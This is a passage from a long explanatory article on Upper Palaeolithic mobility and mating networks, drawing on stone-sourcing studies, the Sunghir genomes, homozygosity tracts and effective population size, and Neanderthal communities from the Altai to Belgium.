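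Schürch, Conard and Schmidt (2025) checked a sample of these identifications in *Examining Gravettian and Magdalenian mobility and technological organization with IR spectroscopy*. They shone infrared light on each artefact and measured the wavelengths it reflected, which depend on the minerals and crystals in the stone. They then trained a neural network on samples of known origin and used it to classify the artefacts. As a second check, they used linear discriminant analysis, the method the Peña Capón team had applied to French and Spanish chert.

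| Source identified by eye | Neural network agreed | Discriminant analysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Bavaria | 17.6% | 47.1% |
| Freiburg basin | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| Tertiary chert, partly from the edge of the Swabian Jura | 82.5% | 60.0% |

The evidence for the Freiburg connection holds up well. But the neural network, which was the more accurate method on stones of known origin, did not classify most of the supposed Bavarian pieces as Bavarian. It often misclassifies Bavarian chert as Swabian because the two formed in the same geological layers. However, it correctly classified 71% of the known Bavarian samples, so it should have classified far more of these pieces as Bavarian if all the identifications had been right.

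The low figure may be partly due to gaps in the reference collection. The most common stone among the supposedly Bavarian artefacts is a striped chert that forms flat plates, and it matches no outcrop known to Schürch and colleagues. In southern Germany, plate-shaped chert of this age occurs only in Bavaria, so some of the rejected pieces may still be Bavarian. The amount of Bavarian stone at these caves is therefore very uncertain. Estimates by eye can also vary widely between specialists. Two analyses of the Gravettian stone from Brillenhöhle, one of the caves, put the share from Freiburg at 0.07% and 0.9%.

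Long-distance transport is still well supported. Schürch and colleagues confirmed that some stone at Gravettian sites came from both regions. The finds from distant sources include cores and waste from shaping them as well as finished tools, so people were bringing blocks of stone into an area that already had good chert. Schürch and colleagues suggest that foragers along the Danube and the Upper Rhine had territories about 300 km across and may have belonged to one social and economic group. However, exchange between separate groups could also have left the same stone. The study tested only pieces already classified as foreign, so it could not have found distant stone that earlier analysts had mistaken for local.

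### Contact, common descent or a broad label

The shared style may be partly a product of classification. Archaeologists assign sites to the Gravettian largely because they contain backed points, so Gravettian sites from France to Russia naturally share them. *Gravettian cranial morphology and human group affinities during the European Upper Palaeolithic* quotes a description of the Gravettian as a "vast meta-culture" made up of several distinct traditions, which resembled one another at certain times but were not uniform throughout its 9,000 years. Classification does not explain why a figure from Austria looks so much like figures from Russia, because archaeologists did not use the carvings' hairstyles to identify them as Gravettian.

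Common descent best explains the ornaments. Of the types found at five or more sites, 76% occur in both the Aurignacian and the Gravettian. Whether a site is Aurignacian or Gravettian accounts for only 1% of the variation in ornaments among sites. People in both France and Moravia could have worn fox and red deer canines because their Aurignacian ancestors had. They may also have inherited the habit of carving women, since there is an Aurignacian figurine of a woman from Hohle Fels, in the Swabian Jura. Common descent is a poor explanation for features that were new in the Gravettian, such as its typical points and the style of the Willendorf and Kostenki figures.

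Those features require contact, and both the stone and the genomes indicate that it took place. But contact need not have been frequent, because a group that has learned a way of carving can teach it to others. If each step covered 200 km, as far as the Freiburg chert travelled, an idea would take about 15 steps to get from the Dordogne to Kostenki. At one step per generation, it would arrive in about 450 years, and archaeologists can rarely date Palaeolithic sites that precisely. One successful visit per generation could therefore have spread a style across Europe, but families who needed somewhere to go in a bad year would have had to know their hosts much better than such rare visits allowed.

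## The Sunghir burials and mating beyond the band

A marriage between people from different camps ties their families together more closely than occasional visits do, and it leaves a record in their children's DNA. One of the best early records comes from Sunghir, a site nearly 200 km east of Moscow where people buried their dead about 34,000 years ago. Sikora, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues sequenced the genomes of four of these people and found no sign that any of them had closely related parents (*Ancient genomes show social and reproductive behavior of early Upper Paleolithic foragers*, 2017). They concluded that small bands in the Upper Palaeolithic already belonged to wide mating networks, as hunter-gatherer bands do today.

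One grave at Sunghir contained a man, and another contained two children lying head to head. Red ochre covered all three bodies, and the mourners left ivory beads and spears, armbands, carvings and arctic fox teeth with them. Beside one child lay the shaft of an adult's thigh bone, which someone had polished, hollowed out and filled with ochre. The four genomes come from the man, the two children and the owner of the thigh bone. Sikora and colleagues also tested two other sets of remains, but one had too little DNA and the other was only about 900 years old.

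Some researchers had expected inbreeding because the skeletons shared unusual features, such as an open seam in the forehead that normally closes in early childhood, and because one of the children may have had a congenital disorder. Archaeologists had identified that child as a girl, but DNA showed that both children were boys.

### How a genome records mating

If a child's parents share an ancestor, both may pass on the same piece of that ancestor's DNA. The child's two copies are then identical along that stretch, which geneticists call a homozygous-by-descent (HBD) tract or a run of homozygosity.

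Suppose a child's parents are half-siblings. At any point in the genome, there is a 1/2 chance that the child's maternal copy came from the shared grandparent, and a 1/2 chance that the paternal copy did. If both did, there is a 1/2 chance that they came from the same one of the grandparent's two copies. The chance that the child inherits the same copy from both parents is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Parents who are first cousins share two grandparents, who are the child's great-grandparents. The chance is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/32, for each of them, which makes 1/16 in total.

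| Relationship of the parents | Expected share of the child's genome in HBD tracts | Average length of a tract |
|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 1/4 (25%) | 25 cM |
| Half-siblings | 1/8 (12.5%) | 25 cM |
| First cousins | 1/16 (6.25%) | 17 cM |
| Second cousins | 1/64 (1.6%) | 12.5 cM |

Tract lengths are in centimorgans (cM). A parent's two copies of a chromosome swap pieces before one passes to the child, and a stretch of 1 cM has about a 1% chance of breaking each time. If the shared ancestor lived *g* generations before the child, the DNA passed from parent to child *g* times on each side of the family, so the average tract is 100/(2*g*) cM long. Long tracts therefore indicate recent inbreeding. An ancestor 15 generations back leaves tracts averaging only about 3.3 cM. In a small population, any two people share many such distant ancestors, so their children have many short tracts even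 if nobody marries a close relative.

The total alone can therefore be misleading. Hunter-gatherers who lived in Sicily about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago had more than 200 cM of their DNA in tracts of 4 to 8 cM. That is nearly 6% of the genome, almost as much as in a child of first cousins, but the child's tracts would be fewer and longer. Posth and colleagues attribute the short tracts to an effective population size of only about 70.

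Very small populations also produce some long tracts. Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021), in *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, looked for people with more than 50 cM of DNA in tracts longer than 20 cM. In a large population, 88% of the children of first cousins exceed this threshold, compared with 20% of the children of second cousins and fewer than 1% of children whose parents are more distantly related. But in an isolated population of 250 people who choose partners at random, 34% of children exceed it, and 8% do in a population of 500.

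### What effective population size measures

In an idealised population of *N* breeding adults who mate at random, each generation adds about 1/(2*N*) to the share of the genome that is identical by descent, or about 0.25 percentage points when *N* is 200. Geneticists estimate effective population size by finding the *N* that would produce the identical tracts they observe.

Effective size is smaller than the number of people alive. *The impact of human dispersals and local interactions on the genetic diversity*, a study of coastal Papua New Guinea, notes that even in a simplified case, effective size reflects only the people who reproduce. If a third of the people alive were adults who had children, an effective size of 200 would mean a population of about 600.

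Effective size also can't separate the number of people from how far they moved. Ringbauer and colleagues point out that tracts become rarer both when a local population grows and when people settle farther from where they were born. The estimate describes the past, too, because tracts of 4 to 8 cM reflect ancestors who lived roughly 10 to 30 generations earlier.

### What the Sunghir genomes showed

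None of the four people were related to the third degree or closer, which rules out first cousins as well as siblings. This was surprising, because the two boys and the owner of the thigh bone had identical mitochondrial DNA, and all four had closely related Y chromosomes. People can share these lineages through a distant ancestor, and in a small population many do.

Sikora and colleagues measured tracts in the three better-preserved genomes, those of the two boys and the thigh bone. The HBD tracts within each genome fitted random mating in a population with an effective size of about 200. Tracts shared between two people gave a higher figure, about 500, for two of the three pairs. A separate model, based on the frequencies of genetic variants, gave 297 (range 158 to 901) for the population of one of the boys. The tract-based estimates were similar to or slightly higher than those for recent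 hunter-gatherers outside Africa, and the closest matches were with genetically isolated groups.

The Neanderthal in the comparison was a woman who lived in the Altai mountains about 120,000 years ago. Her parents were as closely related as half-siblings, and mating between close relatives had been common among her recent ancestors. She had far more HBD tracts than the people at Sunghir, and hers were longer. But she lived more than 80,000 years before them and about 2,900 km away. Sikora and colleagues warned that she might not be typical. Later Neanderthals from Belgium and Croatia lack her long tracts, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*. So she is a poor guide to the Neanderthals whom *Homo sapiens* met in Europe.

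### From a mating pool to a network of bands

A band of 25 people might have eight breeding adults. If they mated only with each other, each generation would add about 1/16 to the share of the genome in homozygous-by-descent (HBD) tracts, as much as if every couple were first cousins. After five generations, that share would be about 28%. The Sunghir genomes fit a mating pool with about 25 times as many breeding adults, so if people there lived in bands of this size, most of them must have found partners in other bands.

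The genomes do not show how large the bands were, however, because a single settlement of 600 people could have left the same tracts. Sikora and colleagues infer small bands from living hunter-gatherers, whose parents, children and siblings make up less than 10% of the people they live with, and from archaeological evidence that Upper Palaeolithic people were highly mobile. The inference is reasonable, since 600 people in one place would soon have exhausted the game nearby. A maximal band has several hundred people, so 600 people would have formed only a few maximal bands at most.

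Sikora and colleagues also suggest that people tended to marry within local subgroups but regularly exchanged partners with other subgroups. The gap between the estimates of 200 and 500 would fit this, because it implies that parents were more closely related to each other than the people in the graves were. But the gap could also arise if the people in the graves lived some generations apart, because they would then share shorter tracts and appear to come from a larger population.

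### Did they live together?

Only the two boys certainly belonged to the same group at the same time. The radiocarbon dates for the four people span about 1,000 years, and the thigh bone could already have been old when the mourners put it in the grave. Sikora and colleagues argue that the four probably belonged together because they had similar grave goods, overlapping dates and very similar ancestry. But similar ancestry only shows that they came from one population, and people from one population could live far apart. The people from Ranis and Zlatý kůň, sites about 230 km apart, also belonged to a single population.

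Even if all four did live together, they form only six pairs. If one pair in ten in their camp were close relatives, the chance of finding none among six pairs would be about 53%. The chance would be 18% if a quarter of all pairs were close relatives, and below 2% if half were. These figures treat the pairs as independent, which is not quite true. The lack of close relatives among the four is therefore evidence against a camp made up mainly of one extended family, but the camp could still have included many relatives.

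Funeral customs may also have determined who shared a grave. At Nebira, a much later cemetery in Papua New Guinea, people buried relatives near each other but in separate graves, while unrelated people sometimes shared one. If the people at Sunghir had a similar custom, the boys would be unrelated even if many people in their camp were related. Other Upper Palaeolithic people did bury close relatives together. *Ancient DNA reveals monozygotic newborn twins from the Upper Palaeolithic* describes identical twins who shared a grave at Krems-Wachtberg in Austria.

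The HBD tracts are better evidence because each person's genome shows how closely that person's parents were related, regardless of who else was in the grave. Each genome also comes from many ancestors, so three people can represent a population's history better than their number suggests. They may still be a biased sample, since few people received such rich burials. Ringbauer and colleagues warn that elite families sometimes marry close relatives when other people do not. That bias would make Sunghir look more inbred than it was, so it does not weaken the finding.

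### Rules against marrying kin

Sikora and colleagues think the people at Sunghir had customs that encouraged marriage outside the group. One of them, Marta Mirazón Lahr, said in remarks published by ZME Science that Upper Palaeolithic groups could use "sophisticated cultural systems" to stay very small within a wide network. But their estimate of 200 assumes that people mated at random, and the tracts fit that assumption, so such customs are not needed to explain the genomes.

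In a pool of 100 men and 100 women, few possible partners are close relatives. If every couple raised two children, each person would have four first cousins, two of them of the opposite sex. Someone who chose a partner at random would marry a first cousin about one time in 50, or somewhat more often if some families were much larger than others. To detect a rule against cousin marriage, researchers would need to show that cousins married less often than this, and three genomes are far too few. The threshold that Ringbauer and colleagues use would not help much either, because with random mating in a population of 250, there is a 29% chance that three people would all fall below it.

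Mirazón Lahr also points out that in most other primate societies, one sex stays in its birth group and the other leaves, which limits inbreeding. These animals have no marriage rules, and people who moved between camps often enough could have avoided close relatives in much the same way. Customs such as the Ju/'hoansi practice of finding spouses through gift partners may have helped, but the genomes can only show that people from different families had children together. If the camps were small, that required regular contact between them, with or without an enforced rule.

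### Other early *Homo sapiens*

Several other early populations were about as small as the one at Sunghir, or smaller.

| People | Years ago | Effective size from HBD tracts | Effective size from tracts shared between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranis and Zlatý kůň | 45,000 | About 300 | About 160 |
| Sunghir | 34,000 | About 200 | About 500 for two of three pairs |
| Sicily | 14,000–13,000 | About 70 | No estimate |

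The genomes from Ranis and Zlatý kůň complicate the idea that early *Homo sapiens* generally had enough partners to avoid inbreeding. In the two highest-quality genomes, tracts of at least 12 cM made up 40–50% of the total length of homozygous-by-descent (HBD) tracts, where a person inherits the same ancestral DNA from both parents. Sümer and colleagues attribute this mainly to a sharp fall in population a few generations earlier rather than to mating between close relatives, though they also see signs of some recent inbreeding. Such a small population may have had trouble coping with new diseases. Of the five immune-system genes examined, the man from Ranis had two identical copies of three, and the woman from Zlatý kůň had two identical copies of one. Today, only isolated populations have similar levels of homozygosity.

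At Sunghir, the effective population size estimated from DNA tracts shared between people was larger than the estimate from HBD tracts, but at Ranis and Zlatý kůň it was smaller. The two estimates for Ranis and Zlatý kůň cover different periods, about 50 generations for the first and 15 for the second, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, family ties between the two sites evidently did not give people enough choice of partners.

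A man from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia, who also lived about 45,000 years ago, had only 3.7% of his genome in HBD tracts. Sikora and colleagues estimated an effective size of 1,203 for his population, but the range of 253 to 7,098 is too wide to show that his population was larger than the one at Sunghir.

Larger surveys suggest that marriages between close relatives were uncommon in most ancient societies. Ringbauer and colleagues found that 54 of 1,785 ancient people (3.0%) exceeded their threshold for long tracts, compared with 9.1% of 1,941 living people. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* found 29 such people among 1,396 ancient genomes. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* does identify two ancient people from the western Maghreb whose parents were probably first cousins.

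Most of the people in these surveys lived long after the Palaeolithic, and only 43 of those studied by Ringbauer and colleagues lived more than 10,000 years ago. All 43 had short tracts of 4 to 8 cM, with a median total of 54.5 cM. The medians for early farming groups in western Eurasia were mostly below 10 cM. The small mating pool at Sunghir was therefore normal for hunter-gatherers of the last ice age.

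Effective population size does not predict which of these early populations left descendants. The estimated size for Sunghir is similar to that for Ranis and Zlatý kůň, but a population related to the people at Sunghir contributed much of the ancestry of the Gravettian people of Moravia, while the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň left no detectable descendants. In Sicily, a person from 14,000 years ago was genetically closer to people who lived nearby 4,000 years later than to a near-contemporary at the other end of the island. A very small population apparently lasted there for thousands of years, though the climate was warmer than in Ice Age Russia or Germany.

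## Neanderthal communities in the Altai, the Rhône valley and Belgium

The Neanderthal woman who was so much more inbred than the people of Sunghir lived in the Altai about 120,000 years ago. Since sequencing her genome, geneticists have sequenced those of many more Neanderthals, including some who lived in western Europe only a few thousand years before the last Neanderthals disappeared. Some were more isolated than others. In the Altai, Neanderthals lived in very small communities and had children with relatives. A man in the Rhône valley belonged to a lineage that may have spent 50,000 years apart from other Neanderthals. But the parents of a woman found in Belgium were not closely related, and she was genetically similar to Neanderthals at neighbouring sites.

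### Fathers, daughters and newcomers at Chagyrskaya

*Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* (Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2022) reports DNA from 11 Neanderthals at Chagyrskaya Cave in the Altai foothills and two at nearby Okladnikov Cave. At Chagyrskaya, one man was the father of a teenage girl, and a boy and a woman were second-degree relatives, such as a nephew and aunt. Two men shared a rare mixture of mitochondrial variants that usually disappears within three generations. These people must have lived at about the same time, and all 11 probably belonged to one community.

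Eight of the genomes were good enough to search for HBD tracts, the identical stretches that a child inherits when the parents share an ancestor. Tracts longer than 10 cM, which come from ancestors within about ten generations, made up between 1.6% and 14.9% of each genome. Tracts of 2.5 to 10 cM made up another 9.5% to 20.5%. All eight people had so many tracts that the community must have been small, since one related couple would have affected only their own children. Mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20, have similar amounts.

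Skov and colleagues then compared the men's Y chromosomes, which come from the father, with their mitochondrial DNA, which comes from the mother. On average, two men's Y chromosomes traced back to a common ancestor only about 450 years earlier, compared with about 4,350 years for their mitochondrial DNA. We would expect this difference if men stayed where they were born and women kept arriving from elsewhere with different mitochondrial DNA. In the simulations that fitted best, the community had 20 members, and 60–100% of the women had come from another community. The two men with the same rare mixture were probably related through their mothers, which suggests that some women stayed.

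The same pattern could arise if a few men fathered most of the children. Skov and colleagues compared the explanations using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra assumptions, with lower scores being better. Movement by women scored 6.2 and a few dominant fathers scored 7.4, a small gap that makes the second explanation about half as well supported as the first. However, the second explanation also requires a community of 300, which is hard to reconcile with so many HBD tracts.

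Women who moved could have carried skills and news, so even these tiny communities had a network of some kind, though probably a small one. If most mothers came from elsewhere and their children still had so many HBD tracts, the communities exchanging women must already have been closely related. A woman at Okladnikov had the same mitochondrial DNA as a boy at Chagyrskaya, and people at both caves made a distinctive kind of stone tool known from only one other site. The tools at Denisova Cave, about 100 km to the east, were different.

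Small communities had lived in the region before. In *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains*, Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) sequenced the genome of a man who lived at Denisova Cave about 110,000 years ago and compared it with other people's genomes.

| Genome | Years ago (genetic estimate) | Share in HBD tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthal woman, Denisova Cave | 120,000 | 20% |
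| Neanderthal man, Denisova Cave | 110,000 | 24% |
| Neanderthal woman, Chagyrskaya | 80,000 | 20% |
| Neanderthal woman, Vindija, Croatia | 50,000 | 14% |
| Three *Homo sapiens* | 40,000, 10,000 and 7,000 | 1–6% |

Massilani and colleagues also simulated groups that exchanged migrants to find which group sizes would produce the observed tracts. The three Altai Neanderthals fitted groups of fewer than 50. The woman from Vindija and the man from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia both fitted groups of more than 50. The Ust'-Ishim man was the only one of the three *Homo sapiens* who lived near the time of the Neanderthals. The model therefore separates eastern from western Neanderthals more clearly than western Neanderthals from early *Homo sapiens*.

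### Thorin's lineage

In 2015, excavators at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter above the Rhône in southern France, began to uncover a Neanderthal man nicknamed Thorin. They have so far found parts of his jaws, 31 teeth and some finger bones. Slimak, Vimala and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* that his lineage split from that of a Neanderthal woman from Vindija, Croatia, about 103,000 years ago. The lineage of the Neanderthals at Chagyrskaya, Siberia, split from hers only about 79,000 years ago. She therefore shared more recent ancestors with the Siberian Neanderthals than with Thorin.

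Slimak and colleagues found no sign that Thorin's ancestors had mixed with other known Neanderthals after the split, except perhaps with relatives of a Neanderthal from Gibraltar. About 7% of his genome was in stretches at least 5 million DNA letters long that were identical in both copies. Those over 20 million letters long totalled 45 million, roughly the level Ringbauer and colleagues used as a sign that someone's parents were as closely related as first cousins. Thorin's people also made stone tools that did not clearly derive from the older traditions of the Rhône valley. Slimak and colleagues conclude that late Neanderthals had much narrower networks than *Homo sapiens*, and that this may have left them vulnerable when *Homo sapiens* arrived. Martin Sikora, a member of the team, expects genomes from other regions to reveal more deeply divided populations, according to *Archaeologists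 discover an ancient Neanderthal lineage* (2024).

The anthropologist John Hawks disagrees with this reading of the split. In *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals*, he argues that two populations can have distant common ancestors without having lived side by side and avoided each other. The ancestors of the Vindija woman probably spread into Europe from farther east, while other populations shrank. For most of the 50,000 years, the two lineages could have been thousands of kilometres apart. Slimak and colleagues' reconstruction allows for this, because in it people related to the Vindija woman spread into western Europe only in the last 10,000 years or so of the Neanderthals' existence.

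Hawks is right that a split date can't show who lived next to whom. The ancestry of another Neanderthal in the same study, a woman from Les Cottés in western France, also makes deliberate avoidance less likely as a general rule. She descended partly from the common late population and partly from a lineage that had split off about 89,000 years ago, so people from long-separated lineages had met and had children.

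The identical stretches in Thorin's genome show that his parents came from a small population, but not how long it had been small. The geneticist Carles Lalueza-Fox told Science News (*Ancient DNA unveils a previously unknown line of Neandertals*) that very long isolation should have left more short stretches than Slimak and colleagues report, though they acknowledge that the genome's low quality may have distorted the lengths.

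### When did Thorin live?

The isolation is measured from the split to Thorin's death, so its length depends on when he died. If he died 50,000 years ago, his lineage had been separate for about 53,000 years. If he died 100,000 years ago, it had been separate for only about 3,000 years, which would need little explanation.

Evidence from the site favours the later date. Slimak and colleagues combined radiocarbon and other measurements on Thorin with dates for the surrounding layers, and calculated an age of about 53,000 to 48,000 years. They prefer a wider range of 52,000 to 42,000 years, because he lay in a small hollow and may belong to a higher layer than the calculation assumed. Remains found in 2023 point to about 42,000 years. The chemistry of one tooth indicates that he lived in a cold, open landscape, which does not fit the warm period around 120,000 years ago. But Europe was also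 very cold between 73,000 and 60,000 years ago, so the tooth alone does not show that he lived as late as 50,000 years ago.

Thorin's mitochondrial DNA suggests that he lived about 100,000 years ago. Mutations accumulate over time, so an individual who lived earlier should have fewer, and Thorin has about as few as Neanderthals who lived long before 50,000 years ago. Slimak and colleagues think that mutations may have accumulated at different rates on different branches of the family tree. When they fixed Thorin's age at about 50,000 years and let the rates vary, the estimated ages of two other Neanderthals came closer to the dates of their layers. This shows that an age of about 50,000 years is workable for Thorin, but the calculation assumes that age.

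A tooth from Couvin in Belgium has mitochondrial DNA from the same deep lineage as Thorin's, and the evidence for its age conflicts in a similar way. Animal bones from the same layer are about 50,000 to 44,000 years old, while the DNA gives more than 100,000 years unless the layer's date is built into the calculation. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, who published the Couvin DNA in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, consider it unlikely that the tooth came from an older deposit. Old remains could have ended up in younger layers at both sites, but an unusual mutation rate in this one lineage would explain both cases. The late date for Thorin is therefore more likely than not, though the geneticist Cosimo Posth told Science News that further work at Grotte Mandrin would need to confirm it.

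### The Neanderthals of the Meuse

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France, most of them in the Meuse basin. All lived within about the last 52,500 years. The best-preserved was a woman from Goyet, a cave in Belgium, who lived about 45,000 years ago. Hers is the fifth Neanderthal genome to be sequenced at high quality.

Between 6.6% and 22.3% of the Goyet woman's genome was in HBD tracts, depending on how much error the method allows for. That range is too wide to rank her against other Neanderthals by the total alone. Studies also count differently. Massilani and colleagues give 14% for the Vindija woman, while Sümer and colleagues give 7.0%. Tract length is more informative. Unlike the Altai Neanderthals, the Goyet woman had no excess of tracts longer than 10 cM, so there is no sign that her parents were close relatives. Her shorter tracts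 still indicate a fairly small population some tens of generations earlier.

The team also looked for relatives among 15 bones and teeth with little modern contamination. Some belonged to the same person, but they found no two people as closely related as first cousins. Even the mother of a newborn boy from Goyet was not among the women tested. This contrasts sharply with Chagyrskaya, but the two caves are not comparable because other people had butchered and probably eaten the dead at Goyet. Sulphur in the bones suggests that these victims came from outside the area. They need not have lived together, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about their group. The lack of relatives is therefore weak evidence about camps in the Meuse basin, and the woman with the best genome may have grown up elsewhere.

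The comparison between sites is stronger because it includes people from Spy, Fonds-de-Forêt and Trou Magrite as well as Goyet. They differed little genetically and were closer to each other than to Neanderthals in Croatia or the Caucasus. Massilani and colleagues measured the difference between populations on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The difference was close to 0 between the women from Goyet and Vindija, in Croatia, but 0.30 between western Neanderthals and the early ones from Denisova Cave. That is slightly more than the 0.27 between the Mbuti of Central Africa and New Guinea highlanders, who are among the most different populations alive today.

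Genetically similar people did not necessarily follow the same customs. The bones at Spy were still in anatomical position, which suggests burial, although some researchers question this.

The western Neanderthals also belonged to more than one population. Besides the deep maternal lineage at Couvin, a woman from Arcy-sur-Cure in France seems to have come from a population that split from the Vindija line about 131,000 years ago. That estimate could be off by about 50,000 years, and her genome is of poor quality. If the estimate holds up, Sikora's prediction of more divided populations is partly right.

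### Harmful mutations

In a small population, mildly harmful mutations can become common by chance. *Where did the Neanderthals go?* describes a possible "death spiral" in which inbreeding causes genetic disease, which shrinks the population further. In its account, Neanderthals "just kept dwindling in population size" until they disappeared.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested this idea by comparing early and late Neanderthals. They compared the number of mutations that change a protein with the number that do not, and applied two scores that predict how damaging a mutation is. None of the three measures differed significantly between the two groups. Genetic diversity had not fallen either, and HBD tracts had not become more common. Two of the three tests came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08 and p = 0.10), so they could have missed a small change. Neanderthals may have carried a heavier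 burden of harmful mutations than *Homo sapiens* throughout their history, but a burden that stayed about the same for 80,000 years can hardly explain by itself why they disappeared when they did.

### How 2,600 breeding adults could be well connected

The Goyet woman's two copies of her genome differed at 1.51 of every 10,000 sites, a figure called her heterozygosity. It can be converted into an effective population size, *N*ₑ. In an idealised population, the two copies of any site trace back to a common ancestor 2*N*ₑ generations ago on average. Mutations can occur on either of the two lines of descent, so there are 4*N*ₑ generations in which a difference could arise. If μ is the chance of a mutation per site per generation, then

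heterozygosity = 4*N*ₑμ

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues use a rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per site per year. With a generation of 29 years, μ is 1.45 × 10⁻⁸, and

*N*ₑ = (1.51 × 10⁻⁴) / (4 × 1.45 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2,600

With an *N*ₑ of 2,600, the two copies trace back about 5,200 generations, or 150,000 years, to a common ancestor, so the figure reflects population size over that whole period rather than the size 45,000 years ago. Periods of low population reduce it sharply. A population with 10,000 breeding adults in nine generations out of ten and 300 in the tenth would have a long-term effective size of about 2,400.

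Heterozygosity is therefore a poor guide to how easily people found partners in a particular century, and long HBD tracts are a better one. A population could lose much of its diversity in an ice age, then spread out again and maintain good connections between its bands. Its members would have low heterozygosity but few long tracts, like the woman from Goyet.

The woman from Denisova Cave had a heterozygosity of about 1.7 per 10,000 sites, which gives an effective size of 2,900, slightly more than at Goyet, even though her parents were close relatives. The three *Homo sapiens* individuals in Massilani and colleagues' comparison had 6 to 8 differences per 10,000 sites, which gives an effective size of roughly 10,000 to 14,000. One of them was the man from Ust'-Ishim. Sikora and colleagues used HBD tracts to estimate an effective size of only about 1,200 for him. *Homo sapiens* clearly had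 a larger long-term population, but that does not establish that its bands in Ice Age Europe were better connected.

### One maternal lineage from Spain to the Caucasus

*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a population that had lost much of its genetic diversity. The team added ten mitochondrial genomes to 49 published ones. Earlier Neanderthals had belonged to several lineages, but 20 of the 22 genomes from between 57,000 and 40,000 years ago belonged to a single lineage, which reached from Spain to the Caucasus. The two exceptions were Thorin and the woman from Les Cottés.

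The surviving lineage began to branch about 65,000 years ago, after more than 30,000 years with no known new branches. Archaeological sites became concentrated in southwestern France between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, during a severe cold phase, and later spread out again. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that most late Neanderthals descended from people who survived the cold there and then replaced or outlasted other Neanderthals.

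"Little diversity" here means that most late Neanderthals in Europe shared fairly recent maternal ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues describe western Neanderthals as more diverse than those in the Altai. Both can be true, because mitochondrial DNA has an effective population size about a quarter that of most other DNA and so loses old lineages much faster. Three Y chromosomes from Belgium belong to lineages that split about 118,000 years ago, so some lineages from before the cold phase had survived.

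The mitochondrial study weakens one argument that Neanderthal groups were well connected. If people from one refuge spread across Europe, their descendants would resemble each other genetically for thousands of years even if they had stopped meeting. This common descent could explain some of the similarity between Belgian sites, and between Belgium and Croatia. It could also explain why Goyet contains nearly all the maternal diversity known from late Neanderthals across Europe. The Goyet woman's lack of long homozygous tracts is harder to explain this way, because her parents had to come from a large enough pool of partners in their own time.

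Researchers disagree about where the late Neanderthals came from. Hawks suggests the east, because the Vindija woman's earlier relatives lived in the Caucasus and Siberia. Fotiadou and colleagues suggest southwestern France, but mainly because so many sites are known there, and archaeologists have worked in that region more than almost anywhere else. The team's statistical checks reduce this sampling bias but do not remove it.

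The studies also seem to disagree about the Neanderthals' final decline, but a sudden collapse is compatible with the nuclear genomes. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the effective population fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, while Bossoms Mesa and colleagues see no loss of diversity. However, the Goyet woman probably died before the fall began, and heterozygosity would have changed slowly even afterwards. If the effective size had dropped to 500 for the whole 2,500 years, only about 8% of heterozygosity would have been lost. The evidence for a collapse, though, comes from a single small piece of DNA.

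### East and west, early and late

Small, inbred communities also lived outside the Altai. At El Sidrón in northern Spain, 13 Neanderthals who lived about 49,000 years ago seem to have belonged to a small community with little genetic diversity, according to *Possible Further Evidence of Low Genetic Diversity in the El Sidrón*. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* links abnormalities in their bones to inbreeding and finds little evidence that harsh living conditions caused them.

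| Neanderthals | Years ago | Evidence of recent inbreeding or a very small community |
|---|---|---|
| Denisova Cave, Altai | 120,000–110,000 | Strong |
| Chagyrskaya, Altai | 80,000 from DNA, 59,000–51,000 from the layers | Strong, in all eight genomes tested |
| Grotte Mandrin, Rhône valley | 52,000–42,000, disputed | Moderate, from one low-quality genome |
| El Sidrón, Spain | 49,000 | Moderate, from limited DNA and bones |
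| Mezmaiskaya, Caucasus | Under 50,000 | Moderate, from one low-quality genome |
| Vindija, Croatia | 50,000–45,000 | No excess of long tracts |
| Goyet, Belgium | 45,000 | No excess of long tracts |

The difference between isolated and connected communities was partly regional, but the Altai genomes are also older than those from Belgium and Croatia, so the effects of region and date are hard to separate. Evidence from El Sidrón and Grotte Mandrin suggests that both kinds of community existed in western Europe at about the same time. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues propose that connections may have come and gone with the climate. Burke and colleagues' habitat maps also suggest regional differences in how Neanderthals disappeared.

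Evidence from Europe about 45,000 years ago largely does not support the contrast between connected *Homo sapiens* and isolated Neanderthals. The *Homo sapiens* from Ranis and Zlatý kůň had many long HBD tracts, while the Neanderthal woman from Goyet had no excess of them. Judging by this small sample, some Neanderthals had at least as wide a choice of partners as the *Homo sapiens* who had just arrived.

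*Homo sapiens* did have a larger long-term population than Neanderthals. This may have mattered if newcomers kept arriving from a big population outside Europe, as in Kolodny and Feldman's model, but the advantage would then come from numbers and migration rather than ties between bands.

Researchers have found no sign that late Neanderthal communities included children with a *Homo sapiens* parent. None of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with nuclear DNA data had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor, while all 13 Eurasian *Homo sapiens* from more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry. Slimak and colleagues see this as part of a wider Neanderthal tendency to limit or avoid such exchanges. But children of mixed couples may have grown up among *Homo sapiens*, or the mixing may have affected only a few Neanderthal groups that nobody has sampled.

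## Simulated Europe and whether better-connected territory decided who survived

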